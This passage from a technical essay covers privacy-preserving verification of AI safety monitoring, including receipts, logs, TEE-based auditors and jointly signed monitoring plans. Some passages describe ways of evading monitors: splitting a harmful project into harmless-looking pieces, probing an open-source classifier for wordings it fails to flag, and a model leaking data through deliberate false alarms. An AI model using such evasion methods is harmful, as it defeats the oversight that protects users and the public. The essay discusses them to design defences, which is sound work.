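The method works less well for receipts, mainly because of timing. Millions of people share a popular site's certificate, but each receipt belongs to one user, who will probably look it up soon after getting it. Only about 70 receipts enter the log each minute, so two receipts from the same minute are very unlikely to share a 16-bit prefix. An operator who assumed that each lookup was for the newest match would usually be right. To prevent this, the user's software would have to wait a random time, perhaps several days, before each lookup, or use a much shorter prefix and download more data.

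A failed lookup also reveals more, since Chrome then sends the certificate and the site's name. A user whose receipt is missing from the log can send just the receipt, which is signed and reveals little because its hashes include secret values. But if the monitor never issued a receipt, she has no hash to look up and has to show someone the exchange.

*Private information retrieval* is a cryptographic method that would let a user's software fetch a log entry without revealing which one. *Notarized Agents* notes that researchers have studied it for certificate logs, but leaves it out of its first version because of the overhead. A simpler solution for screening receipts is for the wrapper to send the log's inclusion proof with the answer. The user's software then needs only the latest checkpoint, which is the same for everyone, and never has to query the log about the user's receipt.

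### Showing an exchange to an auditor

A user who complains to the regulator normally has to send her question, the answer and the secret values. A regulator that handled thousands of complaints would collect some of the most sensitive conversations on the service.

One way to limit this is to put the auditor in a TEE as well. *Agentic Witnessing* (2026) describes an AI agent that inspects private data inside a TEE and signs its findings without releasing the data. In its most private mode, the agent uses a small model that also runs in the TEE. For harder questions it can call a large commercial model, but that model's provider then sees some of the data. A complaint about a medicines chatbot would probably need only the small model, since most of the work is recomputing hashes and reading a short answer.

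A regulator could audit the operator's own files in a similar way. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which the inspector receives only signed hashes and the inspected company stores the texts. The inspector can later require the company to load a random selection into a secure environment, which releases a report in a format agreed beforehand. The regulator of the medicines chatbot could pick 3,000 receipts from the log and learn only how many matched the stored exchanges and how many verdicts a second run of the classifier reproduced. But the operator would have to keep the texts, a privacy risk that receipts alone don't create.

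### Encrypting, batching and deleting

*Notarized Agents* encrypts each receipt so that only the AI agent's owner can read it. The owner's public key is part of the agent's signed access token, so nobody can substitute another key without invalidating the token. Encryption enlarges the receipt's body from 234 to 282 bytes. The signature is not encrypted, so anyone can verify that a genuine service signed the receipt without being able to read it.

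A monitor could encrypt its receipts to the user in the same way, which would hide the hashes, the verdict and the exact time. But an auditor could no longer search the log for blocked requests or outdated rules, and a user who lost her key would lose all her evidence. *Notarized Agents* suggests that a later version could encrypt each receipt to a regulator as well. This would help with audits because the regulator could read receipts without the owner's cooperation, but the regulator's key would decrypt every receipt.

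The operator could publish even less by putting only *batch commitments* in the log. Every minute, the monitor would combine its new receipts into a Merkle tree and publish the root and the number of receipts. Each user would receive her own receipt and a short proof that it belongs to the batch. Outsiders would see how busy the chatbot was but nothing about any single exchange. However, an auditor could no longer search all the receipts to confirm that one was missing.

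A compromise is to publish two hashes for each receipt, one of the nonce and one of the whole receipt. Nobody can guess either, because the nonce is random and the receipt contains a random identifier. A user who never got a receipt could give the auditor her nonce, and the auditor could look for its hash in the log. If the hash isn't there, the monitor registered no receipt for her question.

Deleting data early protects users from later thefts and court orders, but it conflicts with auditing. Kamimura lists limited retention as a defence against guessing, yet the same draft suggests keeping records for at least six months in basic deployments, two years in regulated ones and five years for the highest assurance. A sensible compromise is to keep the log's hashes indefinitely and delete the texts and secret values once the complaint period ends.

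*Anonymous submission* hides who sent a message. With Oblivious HTTP, one company runs a relay that sees the user's address but can't read the message, and another runs a gateway that can read the message but sees only the relay's address. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that this fails if the two companies collude. Apple's private AI service uses relays run by Fastly and Cloudflare, and if they cooperated with Apple, they could identify a user and direct her request to a compromised machine.

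Anonymous questions would make spot-checks more effective, because the operator couldn't guess who was likely to check. But anonymity would also make it harder to notice someone who spreads a harmful request over many innocent-looking questions. Anonymous complaints protect the person complaining, but the regulator can't ask for more details or tell whether fifty reports came from one competitor.

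| Remedy | What it hides | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A secret value in each hash | The question and answer, from anyone who has the receipt | An auditor needs the value from the user, and losing it destroys the proof |
| One keyed hash for all requests | The question and answer, from anyone without the issuer's key | Users can't check their own receipts |
| Encryption to the user | Everything except the header | Auditors can't read verdicts or rules in the log |
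| Batch commitments | Everything except the number of receipts and their approximate times | Auditors can't search the log for a missing receipt |
| Short retention | Old exchanges | Late complaints and audits fail |
| Anonymous submission | Who sent a question or complaint | The recipient can't follow up or recognise repeated abuse |

For the medicines chatbot, secret values and the two-hash log entry would remove most of the risk from published receipts and add very little overhead. Encryption matters more if the receipts have to be public.

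### Verifying what the monitor looks for

All these remedies protect receipts, but the monitor still reads every question. *Auditor-in-a-Box*, a post about using AI models as auditors, observes that the same classifier can look for bioweapons or political opinions. Only its instructions differ, and the people it monitors can't see them.

If the regulator publishes the rules, a user can read them and use the `policy_hash` to confirm that the monitor applied no others. *Enabling Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring through Large Language Models and Trusted Compute*, a short ICML 2026 workshop paper by Ben Penchas and two co-authors, proposes also giving the monitored party a veto. The proposal is for AI companies and business customers who don't want the companies to keep their data.

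Companies have a reason to keep it. A filter that sees one message at a time can miss a harmful project that somebody has split into harmless-looking pieces. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires business customers of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days' retention. Verifiably-Scoped Monitoring would let the company store conversations without being able to read them:

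1. The company and the customer sign a plan, which specifies the permitted questions, the steps of the computation and the form of the output.
2. A program in a TEE generates a key pair and publishes the public key with its attestation.
3. The company encrypts each conversation with that key and stores only the encrypted version.
4. To look for misuse, the company submits a query. The program rejects it if it falls outside the plan. Otherwise, an open-source model in the TEE examines the decrypted conversations, and the program releases only the agreed output.

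Any change to the plan needs new signatures from both sides. If the model flags something by mistake, the customer can appeal by correcting the data or proposing a second query that would explain what was flagged. The program evaluates the appeal inside the TEE. A public record of appeals exposes customers who keep trying small changes until the flag disappears.

The designers have built a prototype that runs the whole procedure in a real TEE. In their example, a user uploads her chat messages, and the company may ask only what percentage of them concern work. The model gemma4-31b checks whether the query is allowed. Once the model has classified the messages, ordinary code searches the result for personal information and suppresses groups smaller than three before the company receives the totals. *Auditor-in-a-Box* gives no figures for how accurately the model classifies conversations or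 enforces the plan. It also acknowledges that the demonstration isn't secure, since anyone can sign in as both parties, and that nobody with a real interest in breaking the system has tried to.

Even in a finished product, the company would have the conversations in readable form before encrypting them, and the TEE couldn't show that the company kept no other copy. So the customer could verify the scope of the monitoring inside the TEE but couldn't rule out monitoring elsewhere. *Auditor-in-a-Box* recognises this problem for audits in general and recommends that auditors with wide access to the company return periodically to check.

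Small outputs can also add up. Even if the program limits each run to a single yes or no, 20 runs are enough to single out one conversation in a million if the plan lets the company choose which conversations each query covers. The plan therefore has to limit the number of queries as well as their content.

Because the model is open-source, a customer can test wordings on a private copy until it finds one that makes the model fail to flag misuse. The designers suggest choosing at random among several models, or letting each side add its own secret filter. A reader commenting on *Auditor-in-a-Box* proposed a closed model instead, but noted that it could leak information through deliberate false alarms. To address this, the reader suggested a majority vote among five models from different countries.

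OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes another approach, Private Safety Processing, in which automated systems look for patterns across a customer's interactions. The content stays on the customer's machines or under the customer's encryption keys, and OpenAI's staff see only the category and severity of an alert. Images flagged as possible child abuse material are an exception, because US law requires OpenAI to report them. The announcement mentions no attestation or jointly signed plan, so customers would have to trust OpenAI about what the systems look for. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, the system doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans.

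A person asking about painkillers can't negotiate a plan with the operator. The regulator or a consumer organisation would have to sign for her, and she would depend on it to refuse a wider scope. In the discussion of *On TEEs for privacy preserving monitoring in AI governance*, one commenter feared that building such systems would make government surveillance much easier, because a small change could make monitoring that protects privacy destroy it. Another replied that users of the main chatbots already share their secrets with large companies and have little protection against misuse. For those users, a published and signed scope is an improvement because changing it would leave a trace, but it would not stop a government that could compel both parties to sign.
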